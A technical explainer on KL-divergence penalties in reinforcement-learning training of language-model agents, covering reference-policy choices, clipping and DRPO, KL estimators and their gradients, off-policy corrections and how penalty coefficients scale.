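The theory behind DPPO is much stricter than the practice. For outputs of T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, one of Qi and colleagues' bounds allows the true improvement to fall short of the estimate by up to 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest shift in any context. With 1,000 tokens, D would have to stay below about 0.0002 to keep the shortfall under 0.1. The support for a threshold near 0.15 therefore comes from experiments.

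DPPO gives no update at all to a token that has gone too far, so nothing brings it back. In June 2026, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replaced this on/off rule with a smooth penalty, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). DRPO multiplies each token's update by

1 − |π − μ| / δ

when the update pushes the probability further from μ, and by 1 + |π − μ| / δ when it pushes it back. With δ = 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.05 gets two-thirds of the usual push. At 0.15 it gets none, and at 0.30 the push is reversed at full strength.

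DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings, which used mathematics problems and models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. With no limit, accuracy dropped during training in three of the six, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. DRPO's advantage over a well-tuned DPPO is less certain, because in one low-precision setting DPPO with a threshold of 0.6 did about as well.

Yao and colleagues give DRPO's threshold δ as 12.5, but that figure is probably the strength of the penalty. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so if δ were 12.5, every multiplier in the formula above would lie between 0.92 and 1.08 and no update would ever be reversed.

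### How small updates add up

Limiting each update does not limit total drift, because the comparison policy moves with the actor. Suppose the shopping agent initially buys the first search result without reading its page 1% of the time, and a faulty reward favours this habit. Each update raises the habit's probability as far as possible while keeping the ratios for both options (buying at once and reading first) between 0.8 and 1.2.

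| Updates | Buys without reading | KL of the latest update, nats | KL from the starting policy, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 38% | 0.009 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 92% | 0.002 | 4.0 |

None of the thirty updates has a KL above 0.017 nats, and their KLs sum to about 0.13, yet the final policy is 4.0 nats from the starting one. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between two nearby policies, so twenty equal steps in the same direction produce about 400 times the KL of one step. A penalty towards the starting policy would increase with this drift, while clipping would permit every update.

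### Resetting the reference

An agent that learns a lot over a long run also moves far from the initial model. Some developers therefore periodically replace the reference with the current actor, which resets the penalty to zero.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β = 0.001, updating the reference policy every 400 steps. The team used each batch of generated data for 16 steps, so the policy that generated it was never more than 16 steps old, while the reference could be 400 steps old. The team explained that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stability.

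The first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 had a very loose step limit. The clip setting was 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise to 11 times its old value before clipping began and could fall without limit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that gain came from the whole training recipe, so it does not show how much the resets contributed.

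*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, gives more direct evidence. (An overlapping team wrote ProRL, an earlier paper on prolonged RL.) The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following over eight consecutive runs, with β = 0.0001. They reset the reference policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, the model kept improving with the same training settings.

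The reset also cleared the optimiser's state, its running record of past gradients, so the recovery could have come from either change. Liu and colleagues say that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. But at β = 0.0001, a token whose log-probability differs by 10 nats between the two policies adds only 0.001 to the penalty, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. Unless the KL estimate was spiking, the old optimiser state seems at least as likely a cause. Later runs also changed the data, the reward and the number of attempts per prompt, so the final gains (14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, for example) don't measure the effect of resetting.

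A more controlled comparison suggests that resets matter little for an ordinary KL penalty. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares three methods with and without a periodically refreshed reference. With a fixed reference, the paper's own method, GGPO, scored 13.6 points lower and AGRO scored 3.6 points lower, but GRPO's results hardly changed. GGPO and AGRO use the reference to construct the target that the actor learns from, whereas GRPO uses it only in an added penalty. Resetting the reference is therefore unlikely to help GRPO as much as it helps GGPO.

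### A moving average of the actor

A reset changes the reference abruptly. The alternative is an exponential moving average (EMA), which moves the reference's weights a small fraction of the way towards the actor's at each update:

reference ← η × reference + (1 − η) × actor

With η = 0.99, the reference closes 1% of the gap each time. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, a paper presented at the ICML conference, work out when this is stable. Let α be the learning rate, g the gradient of the reward, and λ a measure of how steeply the KL rises as the weights move in a given direction. Near the reference, the gap between the actor's weights and the reference's weights follows

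next gap = (η − αβλ) × gap + αg

If αβλ is at most η in every direction, the gap settles smoothly. Between η and 1 + η the gap swings back and forth but still settles, and above 1 + η the swings grow without limit. So a coefficient that is too large for the learning rate can itself destabilise training. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, with a gradient and curvature that barely change. Language-model training usually uses optimisers that rescale each weight's step, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

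Stability here refers to the gap between the actor and the reference, and both can move far from the initial model while that gap stays stable. Suppose the reward pushes the actor 1 unit per update in a constant direction, and the penalty pulls it back by 1% of the gap. With a fixed reference, the actor settles 100 units away. With a moving average and η = 0.99, the gap settles at 50 units, but the actor and the reference both keep moving at half a unit per update. After 1,000 updates, the actor is 525 units from the initial model. If KL grows with the square of distance, the actor's KL from the initial model is about 28 times what it would be with the fixed reference.

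Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. Ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%, and replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised this to 34.8%. Their headline improvement, to about 42%, also depends on the Top-k estimator, a different way of estimating the KL. The moving average improved scores on all seven datasets, from 29.7% to 34.5% on HotpotQA but only from 27.4% to 27.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On six mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts also rose.

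This is the best evidence for a moving reference in an agent task. Some of the benefit might come from a weaker constraint, because a fixed reference with a smaller β would also let the actor move further from its starting policy. Zhang and Ba did need some penalty, since training all the model's weights without one led to collapse.

### The reference as an editor

Ma and colleagues keep the initial model frozen but use it to edit the actor's responses. It receives the question and the actor's response, with instructions to copy whatever is correct and fix only the errors. If the edited version earns a higher reward than the original, the actor also trains to imitate it, as in SFT. A good response gets no correction, however far the actor has drifted from the initial model.

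In their first experiments, Ma and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming tasks. With a standard KL penalty, the reward levelled off, and with no constraint it collapsed. With the editor, which they call an online refiner, the reward kept rising, and so did the KL from the initial model. They had deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the standard penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the KL coefficient to restore stability. The comparison therefore shows how the methods perform when the learning rate is high enough to destabilise training, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary run needs a refiner.

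They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its average score on four programming tests was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% after DAPO with the refiner. The reported 30.8% improvement is relative to the starting model, and the gain over DAPO alone is 3.7 points. Adding the refiner increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours. The DAPO baseline's listed KL coefficient is 0.01, so a baseline with a weaker penalty might have scored closer to the version with the refiner. The refiner also supplies extra correct solutions to learn from, which could raise scores even if it did nothing to constrain the actor.

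The method would be harder to apply to a web agent. If the refiner changes the third click, every later page may change too, so checking whether the edited trajectory earns a higher reward requires running it in the shop again.

### Whether a moving reference still protects the original abilities

The main objection to moving references is that they gradually stop representing the model whose abilities the developer wanted to keep. If the trainer in the earlier example resets the reference after 20 updates, the measured KL after 30 updates is only 0.66 nats, although the agent is 4.0 nats from its starting policy. The new reference already buys without reading 38% of the time, so the penalty now discourages the agent from dropping that habit.

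*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, makes this objection. It describes runs in which reward rises steadily while the KL from the initial model climbs and held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the reference is meant to protect the base model's abilities, it advises keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier. It considers refreshing the reference about every 100 steps safe only with an algorithm designed for a moving reference.

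Research on forgetting gives the objection some support. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting increases with KL from the base policy, measured on the new task. If that relationship is causal, a moving reference should increase forgetting because it permits more total drift. *RL Forgets!* proves a guarantee that depends on KL on old tasks, but KL on the new task could still predict forgetting in practice. By contrast, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes RL's resistance to forgetting to its use of on-policy data, not to KL regularisation. If so, the choice of reference may have little effect on forgetting.

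The experiments on moving references do not settle the question. Zhang and Ba tested question answering and mathematics, the same kinds of task as in training, and Liu and colleagues mostly report scores in the domains they trained on. A direct test would be to train two agents to the same reward, changing only the reference, and compare them on abilities that training didn't cover.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, even though training used a KL penalty and regularly reset the reference policy. A fixed reference might not have prevented this either, because the initial model had learned both languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for keeping to one language, which addressed the problem more directly than relying on the reference but slightly reduced performance.

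### Which reference for which purpose

| Purpose | Policy to compare with | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Keep text fluent, or stay where a reward model is reliable | Initial model, fixed | Useful new habits also incur a penalty |
| Keep abilities from before RL | Initial model, fixed | Include prompts that exercise those abilities |
| Keep skills from earlier RL phases | Policy at the end of the previous phase | Include earlier tasks, and check for inherited mistakes |
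| Keep the best performance reached so far | Best checkpoint so far | Validation tasks may miss exploits and forgetting |
| Continue a long run that has stalled | Periodic reset or moving average | Total drift has no fixed limit |
| Prevent collapse from oversized updates | Policy that generated the data, through clipping, DPPO or DRPO | Small updates still add up |

A developer with two of these purposes can use two penalties, which requires running a second reference model. Penalties towards the initial model and the previous phase's policy, with coefficients β₁ and β₂, are equivalent to one penalty of strength β₁ + β₂ towards a weighted geometric average of the two policies. Whichever reference the penalty uses, logging the KL from the initial model is also useful, because the KL from a reset or moving reference doesn't show how far the policy has drifted from where it started.

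## Computing the KL term and placing it in the loss

After developers choose a reference policy, their software has to estimate the actor's KL divergence from it and turn that estimate into a gradient. Several popular implementations estimate the KL correctly but compute the wrong gradient, so the monitoring chart is accurate even though the updates do not reduce the KL as intended, or, in one case, at all.

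### Why software estimates the KL from samples

The KL over whole responses is a sum over every response the actor could write. Zhang and Ba put the vocabulary of a modern language model at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 150,000 tokens to choose from and responses of 1,000 tokens, the sum has about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ terms. Splitting it by position makes it more manageable:

KL(actor || reference) = E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T ]

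Here KLₜ compares the two policies' next-token distributions at position t, and E is the average over responses sampled from the actor. Once a response has been generated, software can compute each KLₜ exactly, because both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. But this takes a lot of memory. A 5,000-token shopping trajectory would require storing 750 million probabilities for each model. Most training software therefore keeps only the probability each model gave to the sampled token at each position, and estimates the KL from those.

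### k1, k2 and k3

Let p be the actor's probability for the sampled token, q the reference's probability for the same token, and w = q/p. Three estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are in common use:

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is just the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average over the actor's samples is the KL. An estimator with this property is unbiased. But k1 is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference likes the token more than the actor does. k3 adds w − 1, which averages zero because Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1. It is therefore also unbiased, and it is never negative. k2 is biased, though only slightly when the two policies are close.

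For the earlier choice between the size filter and a new search, treating each action as a single token gives these values.

| Sampled token | Actor | Reference | w | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Search | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average over the actor's choices | | | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The true KL is 0.37 nats, which k1 and k3 both match on average. k3 is about as noisy as k1 here because the policies are far apart, but it is much less noisy when they are close. If the actor filters 55% of the time, the KL is 0.005 nats. A single k1 value is then 0.095 or −0.105, about twenty times the true KL in magnitude, while a single k3 value is 0.004 or 0.006.

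### The gradient depends on where the estimate goes

Developers can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. InstructGPT's training subtracted β times the estimate from the reward score, treating the estimate as a fixed number. GRPO adds β times the estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation to compute how the estimate changes with the model's parameters.

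For any unbiased estimator k, the gradient of the KL has two parts, because the actor π determines both how often each token y appears and what k is for that token:

∇ Σ π(y) k(y) = Σ k(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇k(y)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is the same as

∇KL = E[ k ∇log π ] + E[ ∇k ]

With k in the reward, training uses only the E[ k ∇log π ] term of the gradient, and with k in the loss, it uses only E[ ∇k ]. An unbiased estimate of the KL can have a biased gradient in the loss, because differentiating k on tokens already sampled ignores how changing the actor changes the probability of sampling them.

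For k1, the part that the loss supplies is zero. The reference does not depend on the actor's parameters, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, and

E[ ∇log π ] = Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The k1 estimator supplies the full KL gradient when it is placed in the reward. In the loss it adds only noise, and raising β increases that noise.

When k2 is in the loss, its gradient is log(p/q) ∇log π, the same term that k1 contributes when it is in the reward. So k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL. The gradient of k3 in the loss is (1 − w) ∇log π, which averages to −Σ q ∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL.

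For example, suppose a single parameter v sets the actor's probability of filtering to σ(v), the same curve as in the refusal example. When that probability is 0.9, the correct gradient of the reverse KL is 0.198. A positive value in the table pulls the actor back towards the reference.

| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.198 | 0 |
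| k2 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

In this example, putting k3 in the reward pushes the actor further from the reference. k3 is never negative, so it penalizes both actions, and the larger penalty (2.39) falls on searching, which the actor already does too rarely. k1 instead gives searching a bonus of 1.61. k3 in the reward does pull the actor back if it takes up an action that the reference almost never chose, but it is a poor safeguard because it sometimes pushes the actor away. A developer who is unsure what a training library does can run this two-action example through it and check whether searching gets a penalty of 2.39 or a bonus of 1.61.

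*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces these mistakes to several open-source projects and to the pseudocode of well-known papers, including GRPO's. Tang and Munos regard the forward KL that k3 produces in the loss as an accident. To show this, they multiply the added term w − 1 by an arbitrary number λ. The estimate remains unbiased for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of the forward KL, so the strength of the constraint depends on a constant meant only to reduce noise.

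In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, training with k3 in the loss converged to the best policy under a forward KL penalty instead of the policy the developer had asked for. When the loss contained only the k1 term, the KL rose over time, as it would under random drift.

### Responses of many tokens

A response adds another complication, because each token affects what comes later. If the agent clicks through to a brand's page, it may find itself in contexts where it behaves very differently from the reference. The full gradient counts this against the click:

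E[ Σₜ ( log-ratio of token t + log-ratios of all later tokens ) ∇log π(token t) ]

k1 in the reward gives this gradient if the software sums the penalty over the response. A loss that treats each token separately, even with a correct estimator, includes only the log-ratio of token t itself. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient. With k3 in the loss, the result is stranger still. Each token contributes a forward KL gradient, but in contexts that the actor reached, whereas a true forward KL over responses would use contexts that the reference reached. It is not even the partial gradient of any standard divergence between the two policies' responses.

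Tang and Munos compared k3 in the loss with the correct gradient, using Llama 3.1 models on 7,500 mathematics problems. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for reward at β = 0.001, the two methods gave nearly the same reward for a given KL. They suggest that the actor stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be almost equal.

They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, so that the policies started far apart. Putting k3 in the loss barely reduced the KL. The correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient reduced it faster. The full gradient worked especially well when they reduced its noise by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses or by leaving earlier tokens out of the sum. A long agent run lies between these two cases and moves towards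 the second as the policy drifts.

### Four configurations compared

The most thorough comparison comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training set with the k1 or k3 estimator, placed in the reward or in the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference was always the initial model. The actor generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the mean reward of the other four. All the data in this part of the study were on-policy.

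| Configuration | Gradient of the reverse KL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, and the best of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Biased (forward KL at each token) | Stable but weaker |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

The runs with k1 in the loss should have behaved like runs with no penalty, since the term's gradient averages zero, but only some did. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was stable at 0.05 but unstable at 1. (The paper describes Qwen's run at 0.1 as unstable in one place and stable in another.) Shah and colleagues suspect that noise added by the term caused the instability. The Llama runs fit that explanation because they show no clear trend with β, and noise can destabilize one run but not another.

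The two stable configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were compared on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which training had not covered. With Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. With Llama, its gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. These are relative improvements, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 59.5%. k1 in the reward did better in both subjects with both models, but only the Qwen results suggest that its advantage is mainly in generalisation.

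A further test supports the gradient explanation. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss restores both parts of the formula, so k3 should then work as well as k1. Although k3 wrecked training when it was added only to the reward, it was harmless when it was also added to the loss. Qwen trained this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1 did better than with k3 in the loss alone. This setup had the best science scores of any configuration, and k1 in the reward had the best mathematics scores.

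But the same β constrains the policy by different amounts in the two placements. In the two-action example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward, and over a long response the reward version also counts the KL of every later token. Lower coefficients worked better in both stable configurations, so part of the gap could come from a difference in effective strength. Tuning β separately for each placement, or comparing runs that ended at the same KL, would settle this. Shah and colleagues also used coefficients that are high by current standards, which may be why they found a clear difference while Tang and Munos, at 0.001, found almost none.

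Even with a correct gradient, the KL penalty did not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a KL term did better than those with one at β = 0.1. They also measured the forward KL and the randomness of the trained policies, but concluded that neither explained why k1 in the reward generalised better.

### Corrected estimators

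Developers who prefer to keep the KL term in the loss can correct its gradient. Zhang and Ba multiply the estimate by r = p / stop(p), where p is the policy's probability for the token and stop(p) is the same value treated as a constant. Since r always equals 1, the logged estimate does not change. But the gradient of r is ∇log p, which restores the part that automatic differentiation misses. Multiplying k3 by r changes its gradient from that of forward KL to that of reverse KL. Multiplying k1 by r, with k1 treated as a constant, also works and is simpler. Both versions are correct for each token but still omit its effect on later tokens.

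They go on to use more of the information that the models already output. At each position, the Top-k estimator computes the KL exactly over the k tokens that the actor considers most likely and samples one token z from the rest:

Σ p log(p/q) over the top k + (remaining probability) × log( p(z) / q(z) )

A hybrid estimator computes the KL terms exactly for the k likeliest tokens and estimates the rest by sampling. If the 32 likeliest tokens hold 99.9% of the probability, then with k = 32 sampling noise affects only the remaining 0.1%. With k = 0 the estimator is an ordinary sampled estimate, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it gives the exact KL. It stores k numbers per position.

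Differentiating this sum directly gives a gradient with a small error. k1's gradient vanished because the probabilities add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary. They don't over the top k, so an extra term remains in the gradient and moves probability from the top k tokens to all the others. Zhang and Ba cancel this term by adding a correction that has a value of zero but a nonzero gradient.

They tested the estimator on the question-answering agent with a search engine, with a moving-average reference and β = 0.001 throughout.

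| KL term | Average score on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL, corrected | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with the leftover gradient kept | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL, corrected | 42.3% |

Making the reverse KL gradient unbiased and less noisy gained only 1.6 points. Most of the improvement came from deliberately keeping the bias, which acts as a bonus for trying less likely tokens, or from switching to forward KL. This fits poorly with Shah and colleagues' conclusion that an unbiased reverse KL gradient should be the default. An agent that has to discover useful searches may gain more from extra variety than from following the objective exactly. The gains were largest on questions that need facts from several documents. With forward KL, the score rose from 34.5% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, but only from 62.4% to 62.7% on TriviaQA. The estimator was not the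 only change, because the forward KL runs also used half the learning rate.

The sampled token made hardly any difference. With k = 32, dropping everything outside the top k gave 42.2%.

Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to put the KL term. They argue that penalizing each token for the divergence of all later tokens does not help in reasoning and agent tasks, because the responses are long and the rewards are reliable. Their evidence is WARP, which puts the KL over the whole response into the reward and scored 10.6% on the search task, against 31.2% for GRPO. WARP also merges the weights of separately trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of KL placement.

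The argument about length is still plausible. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies randomly by about 0.1 nats, as in the example where the actor filters 55% of the time. The sum then varies by about 3 nats over 1,000 tokens and about 7 over 5,000. At β = 0.1, the 5,000-token sum adds noise of about 0.7 to a reward that is either 0 or 1. With β near 0.001, the noise is small at either length. Shah and colleagues' on-policy experiments stopped at 1,024 tokens (4,096 in the programming task), and nobody has yet run their comparison on long agent trajectories.

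### Data from an older policy

All these estimators assume that the current actor chose the tokens. In most real runs, a slightly older copy did. In the reward part of its update, GRPO corrects for this with the probability ratio described earlier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, point out that GRPO leaves it out of the KL term. The corrected term is

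( p / p_old ) × ( w − 1 − log w )

where p_old is the older copy's probability. If automatic differentiation also runs through p/p_old, this expression repairs the direction of the KL as well, because the ratio then does the work of r. If a programmer treats the ratio as a constant, the term corrects for old data but still has a forward KL gradient.

To keep training stable, DeepSeek-AI adopted the same formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model trained partly on agent tasks. If the actor now gives a token a probability of 0.0001 while the reference gives it 0.5, plain k3 multiplies that token's gradient by 1 − w, or −4,999. Even with β = 0.001, this contributes about 5 to the update, compared with a typical advantage of around 1. With the corrected formula and fresh data, the multiplier is log(p/q), or −8.5, and the contribution is less than 0.01.

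An actor rarely samples a token to which it assigns such a low probability, but an older copy might. If the older copy gave the token a probability of 0.001, the token appears ten times as often as it should, and without the ratio its total contribution to the gradient is ten times too large. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes such updates as noise that builds up and degrades the model's later samples.

The same report's method takes a more drastic measure against stale data. It drops a response's reward part from the update if the response has a negative advantage and the average log-ratio between the older copy and the actor, a KL estimate, exceeds a threshold. The penalty towards the reference still applies to these responses. Because the older copy's probabilities come from the software that generated the text, the filter also catches responses to which the generation and training software assign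 different probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues built a full training method on corrected gradients for several forms of the KL. One version multiplies ∇log π by the probability ratio times (reward − β × log-ratio), which is equivalent to putting k1 in the reward and correcting for old data. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this version scored 52% at its best on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, against 47% for DAPO. The method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference model, so the score does not isolate the effect of the correction.

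Their results do not consistently favour forward or reverse KL either. In another version of the method, forward KL ended at 59% on AIME 2024 and reverse KL at 45%, but on AIME 2025 reverse KL was ahead, 53% to 47%.

An exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, which quickly becomes unusable. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens compounds to about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that common practice is to apply separate token ratios when the KL is in the reward and none when it is in the loss, so no configuration has a correct gradient on old data. Tang and Munos mention that the ratios can be avoided by penalising the square of the whole response's log-ratio, averaged over whatever policy produced the data. The best policy under the penalised objective stays the same.

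### Does a KL term stabilise asynchronous training?

Shah and colleagues found that the choice of KL estimator and its placement affect stability when the training data comes from an older copy of the actor. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with data from a copy up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. With β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no KL term. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, with a lag of 10, showed the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again produced a better final model than k3 in the loss.

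Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Stable Asynchrony*. They followed Shah and colleagues' advice to put the KL in the reward, with β = 0.001, while training Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) with a lag of up to 12 updates. The run still collapsed, and its best accuracy before collapsing was lower than without the penalty.

| | Shah and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
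|---|---|---|
| β | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
| Task | Countdown and MATH | GSM8K |
| Maximum lag, in updates | 5, 10 and 20 | 12 |
| Batch size | 512 | 64 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Training steps | Up to 350 | 400 |
| Graphics processors | H100 | A6000 |

The lag cannot explain the disagreement, since the stable runs included both shorter and longer lags, but the coefficient might. A penalty towards the initial model limits staleness only indirectly, by keeping both the actor and its older copy close to that model, and a coefficient one-fifth as large may be too weak to do this.

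Huang and colleagues also made their GSM8K test deliberately harsh by running it on A6000 processors. Earlier work had found that this generation of hardware widens the gap between the probabilities computed during sampling and during training, which can make a run collapse even without any lag. A KL term towards the initial model does not correct this numerical mismatch.

Their correction for old data could matter as much. They weighted each response by the capped product of its token ratios, and they trace collapse to a few responses dominating the update. They measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w now stands for a response's weight. If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 8 and the others have 0.1, the batch carries about as much information as three equally weighted responses. In their runs, the effective sample size fell before the KL between the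 two copies rose sharply and accuracy dropped. The gradient from a KL penalty in the reward is scaled by the same weights, so it becomes unreliable just when the penalty is needed. A few large weights also distort the update more in a batch of 64 than in one of 512.

To fix this, they shrink the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and subtract a baseline from the reward, chosen to minimise noise. This kept training stable with no KL term at lags of up to 128 updates. On a mathematics task with up to five tool calls per attempt, at a lag of 2, the method reached 27.8% on AIME 2025 in 169 GPU-hours, compared with 26.7% in 420 GPU-hours for training without a lag.

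The two results are compatible. Shah and colleagues showed that a KL term can stabilize an asynchronous run, and Huang and colleagues showed that a weak one can fail in harsher conditions. Repeating the GSM8K test at β = 0.005 and with larger batches would show whether the coefficient or the noise caused the failure. Until then, a team whose asynchronous runs collapse has more reason to check the probability ratios and the effective sample size first, because those measure the mismatch directly.

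### Which tokens count for an agent

The KL should include only the agent's own tokens, because the shop's replies cancel out. But both models assign probabilities to text the agent only read, so software that compares the models over the whole transcript will wrongly include a log-ratio for every word of every web page.

| Part of the transcript | Include in the KL term? |
|---|---|
| Instructions and the user's request | No |
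| The agent's reasoning | Yes |
| Clicks, search queries and other tool calls | Yes |
| Web pages, error messages and other tool output | No |
| Formatting that the surrounding software inserts | No |
| A token with which the agent ends its turn | Yes, if the agent generated it |

Zhang and Ba's search agent applies this rule to the whole reinforcement learning loss, which covers reasoning and action tokens but not the text that the search engine returns. The excluded tokens stay in the context because the agent's next choice depends on them, but they contribute nothing to the penalty or the update.

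The 5,000 tokens of the earlier shopping trajectory added up to 50 nats. Suppose the agent also read 30,000 tokens of web pages with an average log-ratio of 0.002 nats. Including the pages raises the total to 110 nats and penalizes the agent for reading long pages. When software averages over tokens, a less obvious error is to leave the page tokens out of the sum but still divide by all 35,000. The average is then 0.0014 nats instead of 0.01, so the penalty is a seventh of its intended strength, and it gets weaker as the pages get longer.

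The following pseudocode puts k1 in the reward and counts only the agent's own tokens. The name `stop` marks values that the software treats as constants.

```
for each task:
    for each trajectory i:
        own[i]   = 1 for tokens the agent generated, 0 for the rest
        gap[i]   = stop(logp_actor[i] - logp_ref[i])
        score[i] = reward[i] - beta * sum(own[i] * gap[i])

    for each trajectory i:
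        adv[i]   = score[i] - mean(score of the other trajectories)
        ratio[i] = stop(exp(logp_actor[i] - logp_old[i]))
        ratio[i] = min(ratio[i], cap)
        loss    -= sum(own[i] * ratio[i] * adv[i] * logp_actor[i])

loss = loss / (number of own tokens in the batch)
```

Unlike GRPO, this method does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt at a task fails, the scores differ only by their KL penalties. With β = 0.001 those differences are tiny, but dividing by their standard deviation would scale them up to advantages of around 1, and the penalty would produce a full-sized update however small β was. Developers who want GRPO's scaling can apply it to the task reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards.

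To put the term in the loss instead, a developer would leave the penalty out of `score` and add the corrected k3 before the final division:

```
x     = logp_ref[i] - logp_actor[i]
r     = exp(logp_actor[i] - logp_old[i])     # not stopped
loss += beta * sum(own[i] * r * (exp(x) - x - 1))
```

The two versions need different coefficients. In the first, β multiplies a sum over the whole trajectory, and every token's update includes that sum. In the second, each token's update includes only its own log-ratio, so the same β gives a much weaker constraint on a long trajectory.

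## Setting the coefficient: what weak and strong penalties do in practice

Recent reports on agent training use coefficients from 0 to 0.03. Copying one of these values is risky because a β that has little effect in one training program can severely limit learning in another. The effect depends on how large the rewards are, how the software turns them into advantages, and whether it sums or averages the KL over tokens.

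### Why coefficients do not transfer

The best policy under the penalty depends only on the ratio of the reward to β. If a developer raises the reward for success from 1 to 10, β has to be ten times larger to constrain the policy equally. Reward scales vary between agents, and many web agents receive 1 for a perfect attempt. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions by querying a knowledge graph, a database of facts about linked entities. A perfect attempt there receives 2.5: 1 for finding and giving the answer, 0.5 for valid steps, and 1 for retrieving every fact that supports the answer.

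GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the scale of the reward, but if the KL term is in the loss, it also makes the effective strength of the penalty depend on the success rate. With a 0/1 reward and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing only the reward part by this number changes the balance as if β had been multiplied by it. β is effectively halved when half the attempts succeed, and falls to about a quarter of its stated value when one in sixteen succeeds. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the raw reward, on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

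The effect of a given coefficient depends most on whether the KL is summed or averaged over tokens. Suppose an agent takes 10 turns, writes 200 tokens in each, and differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Summing over the whole trajectory gives a KL of 20 nats, while averaging gives 0.01, so the same coefficient produces a penalty 2,000 times larger when the KL is summed.

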